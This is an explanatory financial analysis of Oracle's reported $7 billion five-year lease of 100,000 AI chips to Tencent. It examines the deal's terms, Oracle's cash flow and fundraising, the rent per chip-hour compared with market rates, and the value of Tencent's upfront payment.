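# Why Oracle agreed to lease 100,000 AI chips to Tencent

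## The reported lease and how renting out AI chips works

Oracle is an American software company with a growing cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), which rents out the use of computers it installs in data centres. In 2026 Oracle reportedly agreed to lease about 100,000 AI chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet group that owns the messaging app WeChat. The five-year lease was reportedly worth about $7 billion. An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor, usually from Nvidia or AMD, that companies use to train and run AI models.

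Neither company has said why Oracle wanted the deal, so its motives have to be inferred from what the contract offered and what Oracle needed at the time. The two best-supported inferences are that Oracle wanted cash and more cloud revenue. It was spending more cash than it took in, and Tencent was to pay a large part of the price in advance. There is less evidence that Oracle had idle chips and needed a customer for them. Oracle has reportedly cancelled the deal under pressure from the US government.

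### The terms and the dates

The Financial Times first reported the deal, and Dina (2026) relayed its terms in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*. Tencent would use about 100,000 advanced chips that it could not get in China, housed in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. It would pay about 30% of the price upfront. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, calculates this as roughly $2.1 billion, with the rest due over the five-year lease. US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad.

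The Oracle lease was Tencent's largest overseas, or at least, according to Dina, its largest with a US cloud provider. Wccftech describes how Tencent had earlier reportedly rented Nvidia chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Those contracts covered a large part of Datasection's 15,000 processors. The Oracle lease was worth nearly six times as much and covered more than six times as many chips. Tencent's executives have said that new computing power would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, the company's family of AI models, then to running them, and that Tencent might later rent some of it out to its own cloud customers.

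Oracle and Tencent signed the deal earlier in 2026, but the public learned of it only when the Financial Times published its report on 1 October. Reuters' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) dates the same report to Wednesday 30 September because it was still evening in the United States. The Financial Times reported the cancellation on 4 November.

Nobody has published the month of signing. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that summarised the story, the Financial Times also reported that the lease payments had affected Tencent's cash flow in the second quarter. If so, Tencent had signed the lease and paid something by the end of June. The amounts match surprisingly well, since Tencent's cash flow that quarter was negative by RMB 13.8 billion, or about $2.06 billion, and 30% of $7 billion is $2.1 billion.

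That match is probably a coincidence. The quarterly figure is what remained after everything Tencent earned and spent, and Oracle was far from the only supplier it was paying early. *小微日活3000万*, by the Chinese technology blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), cites figures from Tencent's next results that imply prepayments of about RMB 86 billion (about $13 billion) in the third quarter alone. A $2.1 billion payment could fall in either quarter without being noticeable.

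Oracle's financial year ends on 31 May, so the payment date determines where the money appears in its accounts. A payment in April or May would fall in fiscal 2026, and one in June would fall in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 31 August.

### How good the evidence is

All of these terms come from the Financial Times, which relied on a few unnamed people. RYT9 says the first report had two sources, and Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal*, says the same of the report on the cancellation. Reuters could not verify either story. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions about the second, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), which reprints the Reuters text. Many other outlets covered the deal, but their articles add very little evidence because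 they repeat the same newspaper's reporting. Dina relied on the Financial Times for the signing, and Stan (2026), in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, relied on it for the cancellation.

Comments from Tencent executives offer some indirect support. Chief financial officer John Lo blamed the negative second quarter on heavy spending on AI infrastructure and on prepayments for computing power. On 18 November, chief strategy officer James Mitchell told investors that Tencent was pulling out of some computing contracts it had prepaid. These remarks make it more believable that Tencent was signing such contracts in 2026, but neither man named Oracle, so it remains unclear whether Oracle was party to one.

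Reuters and Ehsan both call the $7 billion figure an estimate, so any number derived from it, including the $2.1 billion upfront, is equally uncertain.

Besides the month of signing, several facts that would help to settle Oracle's motives are missing:

- Nobody outside the deal knows which chips Tencent was renting. Oracle offers both Nvidia and AMD models, as Patrizio points out, and their prices differ a great deal. Without the model it is hard to say what the chips cost Oracle or whether Tencent got a bargain. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, reports an estimate that the hourly price was 43% under the standard rate for Nvidia's H100, which may not be the chip in the contract.
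- The host countries are also unknown. Malaysia is an obvious guess, because Oracle already has several data centres there and Fortune (2024) reported an Oracle cloud investment in the country similar in size to a $6.2 billion pledge from Amazon. Indonesia is possible too.
- It is unclear whether Tencent ever paid the upfront money and, if it did, whether Oracle has given it back. Mitchell expects cash outflows from prepayments to fall and perhaps to reverse in some quarters, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). That would fit a refund from Oracle, and it would fit refunds from other suppliers just as well.
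- Oracle has not said whether it counted the contract in its backlog, the total of contracted revenue that it has yet to earn.
- The published accounts leave it uncertain whether the chips were already in place. Dina writes of chips that "sit in" Oracle's data centres, while Patrizio treats the upfront payment as funding for infrastructure that Oracle still had to build. These may just be two journalists' choices of wording, but the difference bears directly on whether Oracle had empty capacity to fill.

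### How a cloud company earns money from chips

Renting out AI chips is more like renting out commercial property than selling software. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but a cloud company that wants to rent out another 10,000 chips has to find space for them and then buy them.

To rent out AI chips, a cloud company first needs a building and enough electricity to run it. Oracle often rents this space from a specialist. The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership* describes a plan for Oracle to lease facilities on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a Singapore operator, and to be the only tenant on certain plots. Cloud companies make these multi-year commitments well before their customers pay. By December 2025, Oracle, Microsoft, Meta and others had committed a combined $500 billion to data-centre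 leases in the coming years, according to Financial Express' *Oracle at the centre of AI-fuelled rent spree* (2025).

Next the company buys the chips and the servers, cables and cooling equipment they need. This is capital spending, which is money spent on data centres, chips and other equipment that lasts several years. The company pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years the equipment is in use, so it reduces profit gradually. A company in the middle of building data centres can therefore report a healthy profit while its bank balance shrinks.

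A cloud company starts to earn only when it switches the chips on for a customer. Accounting rules let it recognise revenue month by month as it delivers the service, however large the signed contract is. The signed but undelivered part is its backlog, which companies report as remaining performance obligations (RPO). Customers have not yet paid for the backlog, apart from any early payments, and it turns into revenue only if the cloud company finishes building and the customer stays.

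In Oracle's largest reported rental deal, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in 2025 to rent 4.5 gigawatts of computing power (companies measure the biggest deals by the electricity the machines draw). w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025) put the price at about $30 billion a year, when Oracle's whole data-centre infrastructure business was bringing in $10.3 billion. Before collecting that rent, Oracle would have to pay for far more capacity than it had ever run. The Tencent lease was worth about a twentieth as much, averaging $1.4 billion a year.

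The usual measure of this strain is free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building. An upfront payment from a customer counts as cash from operations, so it raises free cash flow as soon as it arrives, before the company has earned any revenue from it.

Here is how the reported terms would have played out, in billions of dollars, assuming for simplicity that Oracle delivers the same amount of computing each year, Tencent pays the remaining 70% in equal yearly instalments, and Oracle counts the full contract in its backlog.

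| | Cash from Tencent | Revenue for Oracle | Backlog remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 2.10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Year 1 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Year 2 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Year 3 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Year 4 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Year 5 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0 |

Both columns of income add up to $7 billion. The upfront payment affects only when Oracle receives the cash, so the revenue column would be the same without it. In effect, Tencent would have been lending Oracle money, and Oracle would have repaid it in computing time. The table leaves out Oracle's costs, which depend on the type of chip, and that is unknown.

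The same payment reduces the customer's cash flow by as much as it increases the supplier's. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent counts its prepayments in operating cash flow, which fell from RMB 52.7 billion in the second quarter to RMB 2.6 billion in the third. Free cash flow in the third quarter was negative RMB 69.1 billion; without the prepayments, it would have been positive RMB 16.9 billion.

A company that rents out chips also risks having them become outdated quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that he expected equipment prices to stay high through 2027 and then fall substantially in 2028, and that computing efficiency was doubling every year. If he is right, customers will benefit, but a company that bought its chips in 2026 will be competing with newer, cheaper machines halfway through a five-year lease. A long fixed-price contract shifts much of that risk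 to the customer, as long as the customer keeps paying until the end.

### Three possible motives

Given how this business works, Oracle may have wanted Tencent as a customer for any of three reasons. All three could be true, but each leads to different expectations about the deal.

Oracle may have wanted the cash early. Dina notes that its free cash flow had been negative for several quarters, and Patrizio argues that the upfront payment would have given it substantial funding for its data centres. A company in that position might accept a lower total price to get more of the money early. On this view, the 30% upfront payment is the most important term in the contract.

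Another possible explanation is that Oracle needed to fill capacity. Once Oracle has bought a chip and committed to the building that houses it, the chip costs nearly as much idle as in use, so almost any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep is better than none. This too would explain a low price, but only if Oracle already had the chips or the space and lacked other customers who would pay more.

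The last is revenue growth. In that case, Oracle would have wanted the contract for the $1.4 billion a year and the certainty of a five-year commitment, even if it had to buy every chip specially and Tencent paid nothing in advance.

A low price would therefore be consistent with either of the first two motives. It would be more useful to know whether Oracle already had the chips when it signed the lease. If they were installed and unrented, the lease was almost pure gain for Oracle, in cash as well as revenue. If Oracle still had to buy them, it had no idle chips to rent out, and the lease would have eased its cash shortage only to the extent that Tencent paid before Oracle had to pay its suppliers.

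## What Oracle's accounts and fundraising show about its need for cash

Oracle reports its cash flow every quarter, so its need for money is far easier to document than the lease itself. The reported payments imply that the two companies had signed by the end of June 2026. If so, Oracle's managers based their decision on fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May, and on what they expected to happen next. A credit downgrade in July and a large sale of shares and bonds in November came too late to influence them, but both help show how strained Oracle's finances were.

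### Fiscal 2026

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that it files with US regulators, gives the figures behind its free cash flow. Over the year Oracle took in $31,977 million from its operations and spent $55,663 million on data centres and equipment:

$31,977 million − $55,663 million = −$23,686 million

A year earlier, Oracle's operating cash flow minus its capital spending was −$394 million, so until then it had been paying for nearly all of its own growth. Between the two years, operating cash flow rose by 54%, but capital spending rose by 162%. Oracle was profitable throughout, with net income of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026, helped by a one-off pre-tax gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip designer Ampere.

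The deficit did not build up evenly. In its September results, Oracle (2026) broke the year down by quarter (in billions of dollars):

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| September–November 2025 | 2.1 | 12.0 | −10.0 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 |
| March–May 2026 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 |

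Oracle ran up $21.5 billion of the year's deficit in the six months to the end of February. It signed the Tencent lease in the following months, or possibly late in that period, so it was probably negotiating when its cash flow was at its worst. The deficit was much smaller in the spring quarter, partly because customers' upfront payments supplied $4.6 billion of operating cash. Without them, it would have been about $6.5 billion.

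Oracle was also spending more than it had planned. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle expected capital spending of $50 billion for the year, and the company finished nearly $6 billion above that. On the day of Fortune's report, Oracle announced what it called its best quarter in 15 years, and its stock rose almost 10% in late trading. In early 2026 at least, shareholders were willing to overlook the cash deficit for the sake of growth.

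To cover the gap, Oracle announced plans in February to raise up to $50 billion from debt and shares, and it said it had raised $30 billion of this within days. About $25 billion came from bonds and $5 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and later convert into ordinary shares. Including earlier sales, Oracle issued $43 billion of bonds in fiscal 2026. It also arranged to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares gradually at market prices, but had sold none by the end of May.

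Oracle's borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in the year to May 2026. Most of the increase came in the second half. Long-term borrowings rose from $85.3 billion in May 2025 to $100.0 billion at the end of November, according to Oracle's balance sheet for that date, and then to $122.3 billion by May 2026.

Oracle also has to pay rent. Its long-term liabilities for operating leases, which include rented data centres, more than doubled in fiscal 2026, from $11.5 billion to $26.6 billion. Oracle signs data-centre leases years ahead, and that figure leaves out leases that have not yet started, because accounting rules keep them off the balance sheet until the tenant can use the building. Oracle lists these future leases among its largest contractual obligations.

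The price of insuring Oracle's debt was already high by this time. A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a price of 198 means paying $198,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. A rising price means that investors see more risk, or at least want more protection. The price for Oracle peaked at 198.18 on 27 March, according to *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

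On 10 June, when the lease may or may not already have been signed, Oracle forecast in its annual results that it would raise about another $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of shares it had already announced (Oracle, 2026). It did not expect to issue any more debt in calendar 2026. *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell 9% in late trading after the results, even though its revenue and earnings beat forecasts.

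Oracle planned about $70 billion of its own capital spending in fiscal 2027, plus $20 billion to $25 billion that it expected customers to repay. Analysts had expected $67.7 billion in total, according to Outlook Business. Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, gave no timetable for the repayments. Jacob Bourne, an eMarketer analyst quoted in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, thought the demand was real but that "the funding question is getting harder, not easier".

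### The summer after the lease

The first quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from June to August, so most of it probably fell after the signing. Oracle's operating cash flow nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $23.1 billion, and it still ran a deficit:

$23,103 million − $28,499 million = −$5,396 million

In those three months Oracle spent more on data centres and equipment than in all of fiscal 2025. Customers had paid $11.4 billion upfront; without that money, the deficit would have been $16.8 billion.

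Oracle also completed its $20 billion programme of share sales during the quarter. It received $19.9 billion after costs and needed $5.4 billion of that to cover the deficit, $4.2 billion to repay debt and $1.6 billion for dividends. Oracle added most of the rest to its cash. Its borrowings fell slightly, to $125.3 billion.

Oracle kept its full-year forecast for capital spending at $90 billion to $95 billion. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's September call with analysts, adds that Oracle expected to pay no more than $70 billion of this in cash, net of customers' prepayments. Oracle had already spent $28.5 billion in the summer quarter, so the forecast leaves $61.5 billion to $66.5 billion for the other nine months, an average of roughly $21 billion to $22 billion a quarter. That slowdown is believable but not certain, given how far Oracle overshot its target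 in fiscal 2026.

In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle to BBB−, one grade above "junk" (debt that agencies consider speculative). S&P said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend in advance on AI, according to 赵, who cites Bloomberg. The price of default swaps on Oracle's debt then rose slightly above its March peak, to 198.23.

A cut to junk would hurt Oracle more than it would a small borrower. Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell Oracle's. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade US corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance. After July it therefore had a stronger reason to find money that did not count as new borrowing. Since the lease probably came first, this may explain why Oracle would want to keep it, but not why Oracle signed it.

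### The limit on new fundraising

By late October, Oracle's shares had lost a third of their value since the start of the year. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) describes how the company tried to reassure investors on 28 October. Oracle committed to raising no more than $20 billion of new money before the end of May 2030, half from shares and half from debt. It also expected free cash flow of $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected another deficit.

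The limit does not cover all of Oracle's financing. It excludes borrowing to replace old debt, so Oracle can still sell bonds to repay loans as they fall due. It applies only to money raised by selling shares or taking on debt, and Oracle told investors that it would also reduce its upfront costs through supplier credit, customer prepayments and equipment that customers provide.

The cash-flow target requires an improvement of almost $54 billion in three years. Oracle expects its spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It expects free cash flow to stay negative for more than another year, turning positive only in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

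Investors liked the announcement. The shares rose by as much as 14% during the day and closed 10.7% higher, at $144.54.

Five days later, on 2 November, Oracle used up the whole allowance by filing to sell $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds. *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the stock closed that day at $119.22, 17.5% below its level on 28 October, although more than half of the fall came before the filing. Maxson had described the $20 billion as "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle", so Oracle had been open about its intention to raise the money, but many shareholders had apparently assumed that it would take longer than a week.

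In June, Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, and the summer's share programme and the November sale add up to exactly $40 billion. The debt came earlier than planned, though, because in June Oracle had expected to issue no more in calendar 2026. It may have needed the money sooner than it thought, or it may have wanted to borrow before conditions got worse. Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) gives the purpose only as general corporate use, which can mean almost anything from building data centres to paying dividends.

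### What the November money cost

Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) calculates that this was 11.2% below the $130.67 close on Friday 30 October, the last closing price listed in the sale documents. The discount was only 2.7% against Monday's close, because the shares fell nearly 9% that day as the news spread. The fall still hurt Oracle, which at Friday's price could have raised the same amount by issuing about 76.5 million shares, almost 10 million fewer.

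The bonds are a better measure of how lenders' views had changed, because Oracle had sold similar ones in February. Bond investors compare a company's interest rate with the rate on US government debt of the same length. The difference, called the spread, is what they charge for the risk of lending to the company. Ehsan sets the two sales side by side:

| Year of repayment | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Spread in November (basis points) | Spread in February (basis points) |
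|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.00 | 7.00% | 240 | 95 |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.45% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.85% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 | 2.50 | 8.00% | 310 | 145 (2036 bond) |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 8.65% | 335 | 170 |

Spreads roughly doubled on the longest bonds and rose by a larger percentage on the shorter ones. Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the $10 billion, around $160 million more than it would have paid at February's spreads.

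The rating agencies were less worried than investors. S&P kept Oracle one notch above junk with a stable outlook. Moody's and Fitch both rated it one notch higher, though Moody's outlook was negative. Fitch did not expect Oracle to raise significant new capital for some time after the sale. Ehsan puts Oracle's total debt at $169 billion, compared with $129.5 billion of borrowings in the annual report. He does not explain the difference, but he is probably also counting leases.

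Oracle's borrowing conditions worsened again within weeks. On 4 December the price of five-year default swaps on Oracle reached a record 384.87 basis points, or about $385,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. The price had clearly almost doubled, though a precise comparison is unwise because this figure comes from a different data provider than the March and July ones. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, a percentage point more than it had agreed to pay on new 2031 bonds a month before.

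The trigger that day was a report that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. If OpenAI, one of Oracle's biggest customers, cannot pay its rent, Oracle will be left with data centres built with borrowed money. But default swaps had already been close to 364 the day before, so most of the increase since the summer came before the OpenAI news.

### The case that Oracle had enough money

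None of this means Oracle was about to run out of cash, and there is a reasonable argument that it was never seriously short of money.

Investors kept giving Oracle the money it asked for. Orders for the November shares came to several times the number on sale, and the buyers included sovereign wealth funds and existing shareholders, according to *甲骨文百億美元配股中65%配售給10名投資者* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. The ten largest buyers took 65% of the shares. The next day the stock recovered by about 6%, which Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, attributes to relief that the funding question was settled.

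Oracle also had large reserves at the end of May, when it was deciding on the lease or shortly afterwards. It held $31.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. It had not drawn on a $10 billion credit line, and it told shareholders that its resources would cover its needs for at least the next twelve months. It had paid $5.8 billion in dividends during the year, well over twice what Tencent was reportedly going to pay upfront. If Oracle had desperately needed $2 billion, it would probably have turned to these funds first.

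Oracle could say that it was running a deficit to build for customers who had already signed, which is healthier than running one because sales are falling. In March it told investors that it would not have to raise extra money for most of its new large AI contracts, because the customers were paying in advance or supplying the chips themselves.

Oracle's cash reserve of $31.9 billion in May is weaker evidence against a need for cash than it looks, because the company had raised $48 billion from investors during the year. Without that money, it could not have paid for its data centres nearly as quickly.

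By a rough calculation, Oracle still needed up to about $36 billion for fiscal 2027. Its operations brought in $11.7 billion in the first quarter, excluding customers' prepayments. If the other three quarters are similar, the year's total will be about $47 billion, against net cash spending on data centres of up to $70 billion, leaving a gap of up to $23 billion. Dividends at the current rate add about $6 billion to that gap, and the debt that was due within a year at the end of May adds another $7 billion. Oracle planned to raise $40 billion. The estimate is crude because Oracle's cash flow varies a lot from quarter to quarter, but it suggests that Oracle was raising about as much as it needed and not simply taking advantage of willing investors.

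A signed contract with a company that is losing money offers less reassurance than the same contract with a profitable one, and the market's reaction to OpenAI's missed target suggests that lenders had this in mind. Tencent would have been a safer tenant, at least financially.

Oracle needed outside cash in the first half of 2026 and could get it on reasonable terms. In February it could borrow for five years at 4.95%. The terms of 7% and more came in the autumn, so using them to judge the spring deal would overstate the pressure on Oracle when it signed. Its managers may have seen higher costs coming, since they knew the company's spending plans better than outsiders did, but there is no public evidence of what they expected.

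### Why a need for cash does not explain one contract

Oracle would have run a large deficit in fiscal 2026 with or without Tencent. The deficit gave it a reason to favour any customer willing to pay early, and it had several. Its accounts combine these customers' payments, and according to Ehsan the documents for the November sale do not link the money to any particular contract or data centre. These totals therefore cannot show why Oracle agreed to a particular lease.

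A shortage of cash could even have been a reason for Oracle to turn Tencent down, if Oracle still had to buy the 100,000 chips and they would have cost more than Tencent was going to pay in advance.

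## What the reported price and upfront payment were worth to Oracle

If Oracle still had to buy the 100,000 chips, Tencent's upfront payment would probably not have covered them. Tencent was to pay about $21,000 per chip upfront, and a new Nvidia chip with its share of the server seems to cost Oracle more than twice that. The value of the lease therefore depends on the total price, which works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour of use. That was cheap for 2026, and the upfront payment accounts for very little of the discount.

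### The price per chip-hour

Companies usually quote rents per chip-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. The reported terms convert as follows:

$7 billion ÷ 100,000 chips = $70,000 per chip

$70,000 ÷ 5 years = $14,000 per chip per year

$14,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = $1.60 per chip-hour

This assumes that Oracle delivers every chip on the first day and bills for every hour of the five years, whether or not Tencent uses the chips. If Oracle instead delivered the chips evenly over the first year and the lease still ended on the same date, Tencent would have each chip for an average of four and a half years, and the price would be $1.78.

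The reported 100,000 chips and $7 billion are also round numbers. The rent would be $1.90 per chip per hour with 90,000 chips and a price of $7.5 billion, or $1.35 with 110,000 chips and $6.5 billion. The $7 billion may also cover storage, networking and support, in which case the rent for the chips alone would be lower.

Downing reports an estimate that $1.60 is 43% below the usual rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. That implies a usual rent of about $2.80.

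### What other customers were paying

The $2.80 is a reasonable price for an H100, at least for short rentals. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put its H100 spot index at $2.82 in March 2026. A spot price is what a customer pays to rent a chip at short notice, without a long commitment. The firm also listed H100 rents of $2.00 to $2.70, apparently for a different contract length.

Rents rose during the year, most of all for newer chips. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz tracked the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, on a price index run by the computing marketplace Ornn. Its rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the B200's rent on Ornn had reached $6.75 by 7 September. The H100's rent had risen by 22% in a month because companies that could not get enough of the latest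 chips were settling for old ones.

List prices also rose. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, raised its H100 rate by 17% and its rate for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, by 21% from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. But customers often pay less than the advertised rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

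| Chip | Rent per hour | Date in 2026 | Source | Tencent's $1.60 is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.82 | March | SemiAnalysis | 43% |
| H100 | $3.28 | 7 September | 정 | 51% |
| H100 | $2.74 | mid-October | EconoTimes | 42% |
| H100 | $4.50 | from 1 October | TMTPost | 64% |
| H200 | $4.56 | 7 September | 정 | 65% |
| B200 | $2.31 | early March | Tunguz | 31% |
| B200 | $4.95 | about six weeks later | Tunguz | 68% |
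| B200 | $6.75 | 7 September | 정 | 76% |
| B300 | $9.50 | from 1 October | TMTPost | 83% |

Tencent's discount ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on the chip and the month. The indices are also inconsistent with each other. In March, a B200 on Ornn was cheaper than an H100 on the SemiAnalysis index, although the B200 is the better chip.

Rental prices depend as much on the supplier as on the chip model. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found H100s offered in 2026 for as little as $1.49 an hour on small marketplaces and more than $12 at the largest cloud companies. Oracle competes with both the large cloud companies and specialist providers. In a later survey, from September, IntuitionLabs put hourly rates for rentals without a commitment at $6.88 to $14.24 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and $1.99 to $6.79 at specialist providers.

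None of these is the right comparison for a customer that commits to 100,000 chips for five years. SemiAnalysis keeps separate price indices for each major chip and for contracts of different lengths, from hourly rental up to five years, according to its article *The Great GPU Shortage*. It sells the detailed figures to clients, and there does not seem to be a good public series for five-year rents.

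Tencent's earlier contracts with Datasection, worth more than $1.2 billion, are closer. Wccftech identifies the chips as B200s, and an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives the length of the contracts as three years, with options to extend. Even if Tencent took all 15,000 of Datasection's chips, it was paying about $3.04 an hour:

$1.2 billion ÷ 15,000 chips ÷ 26,280 hours = $3.04

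If Tencent took fewer chips from Datasection, it was paying more for each one. Oracle's price was barely half of Datasection's. Datasection's small size and its use of a third party to deal with Tencent could each have raised its price, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Oracle was offering something different, such as older chips, or accepted a lower rent.

### What the upfront payment was worth

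The $2.1 billion upfront comes to $21,000 per chip, or a year and a half's rent in advance.

Tencent's upfront payment was useful to Oracle but not transformative. Oracle spent about $28 billion on data centres and equipment in the summer quarter, so the payment would have covered 7% of that, or roughly a week's spending. It was a larger share of the upfront payments Oracle received from customers. If it arrived between March and May, it made up nearly half of that quarter's $4.6 billion. If it arrived between June and August, it made up less than a fifth of $11.4 billion.

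The payment would also have saved Oracle interest. Borrowing $2.1 billion at 8%, about what Oracle agreed to pay on new bonds in November, costs $168 million a year. At about 5%, the rate Oracle could get in February, it would cost roughly $105 million a year.

To compare the lease with one that has no upfront payment, it helps to treat Tencent's $21,000 as a loan. Suppose Oracle repaid it in 60 equal monthly instalments at 8% interest. Each instalment would be about $426. Tencent would still owe $49,000 per chip, which is $817 a month if it pays evenly. A customer paying nothing in advance would have to match the two together:

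$426 + $817 = $1,243 per chip per month

$1,243 ÷ 730 hours = $1.70 per chip-hour

Getting 30% of the money early was worth about 10 cents an hour to Oracle, less than a tenth of the $1.20 gap between Tencent's price and the $2.80 for an H100. At 5% interest, the equivalent price without an upfront payment falls to $1.66. Even at 20%, a rate that would suggest a company in real distress, it only reaches $1.88.

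The interest rate needed to explain the whole gap is about 5.6% a month, but Oracle was paying about 5% a year in February and about 8% a year in November. If Oracle could have rented the chips to someone else at $2.80, it gave up about $5.3 billion in rent over five years to receive $2.1 billion early. A competent finance department would not agree to that while investors were still buying Oracle's bonds.

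An upfront payment can be worth more than the interest it saves. It does not count as new borrowing, so it puts less pressure on a credit rating than a bond does, and it protects the supplier if the customer later stops paying. These benefits might justify a few more cents but are unlikely to justify a dollar.

The upfront payment would also have obliged Oracle to provide $14,000 worth of service per chip each year for five years while collecting only $9,800. If Oracle had spent the $2.1 billion on a data centre in Texas, it would still have owed Tencent working chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent would presumably have wanted its money back if Oracle failed to provide them.

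### Set against the cost of the chips

A large order from 2025 is the best public guide to what Oracle pays for new chips. ABI Research's *Oracle’s US$30 Billion OpenAI Contract Set to Test Its AI Infrastructure Build-Out* reports that Oracle planned to spend around $40 billion on Nvidia's GB200, possibly for more than 400,000 of them. That is about $100,000 each, or about $50,000 per GPU, since a GB200 contains two Blackwell GPUs and a conventional processor. The price is high enough that it probably includes the servers around the chips.

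At $50,000 per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would cost $5 billion. Tencent's advance would have paid for 42%, leaving Oracle to find the other $2.9 billion. If the order was for 400,000 single GPUs, as a literal reading of "chips" would suggest, the total doubles to $10 billion and Tencent's share falls to 21%. The chips would then have cost more than the lease was worth, so it is hard to believe that Oracle was planning to buy them specially for Tencent.

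The result is different for older chips. If we assume that an H100-type chip and its share of a server cost $30,000, the upfront payment would cover 70% of the total cost, and Oracle would have to find the remaining $900 million. If Oracle already owned the chips, it had spent the money before the lease began and could use the whole $2.1 billion for other things.

Patrizio is therefore right that the payment would have helped fund Oracle's data centres, but for new chips Oracle would still have contributed more money than Tencent.

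### How Oracle gets its customers to pay for equipment

In 2026 Oracle was asking customers of all kinds to pay for some or all of the equipment they used, so Tencent's upfront payment was not an unusual concession.

In March, Oracle announced customer-funded contracts worth more than $29 billion. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said the approach let Oracle "continue expanding without any negative cash flow", according to Fortune. He can only have meant the new contracts, because Oracle's free cash flow for the quarter he was describing was negative $11.5 billion. The company was still paying for capacity it had promised to earlier customers.

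By September, Oracle normally signed large AI contracts this way. Oracle (2026) announced more than $30 billion of new contracts in the summer quarter and said they would not change its plans to raise capital. In Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Maxson says the vast majority of these contracts used upfront payments, customer-supplied hardware or something similar.

Magouyrk described three versions to analysts:

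- Oracle arranges credit with its suppliers, so that it pays for the equipment as the customer pays Oracle.
- The customer buys the chips, and Oracle installs and runs them in its data centres. This is customer-supplied hardware, which Oracle calls "bring your own hardware".
- The customer pays Oracle in advance, and Oracle uses the money to buy the equipment.

He corrected an analyst who thought these contracts involved no capital spending. When Oracle buys the chips with a customer's money, the purchase still appears in Oracle's capital spending, but Oracle claims it doesn't have to find extra cash of its own.

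This is why Oracle reports its capital spending both before and after customers' prepayments. In the summer quarter, the figures were $28.45 billion and $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, so prepayments covered about 37% of the spending.

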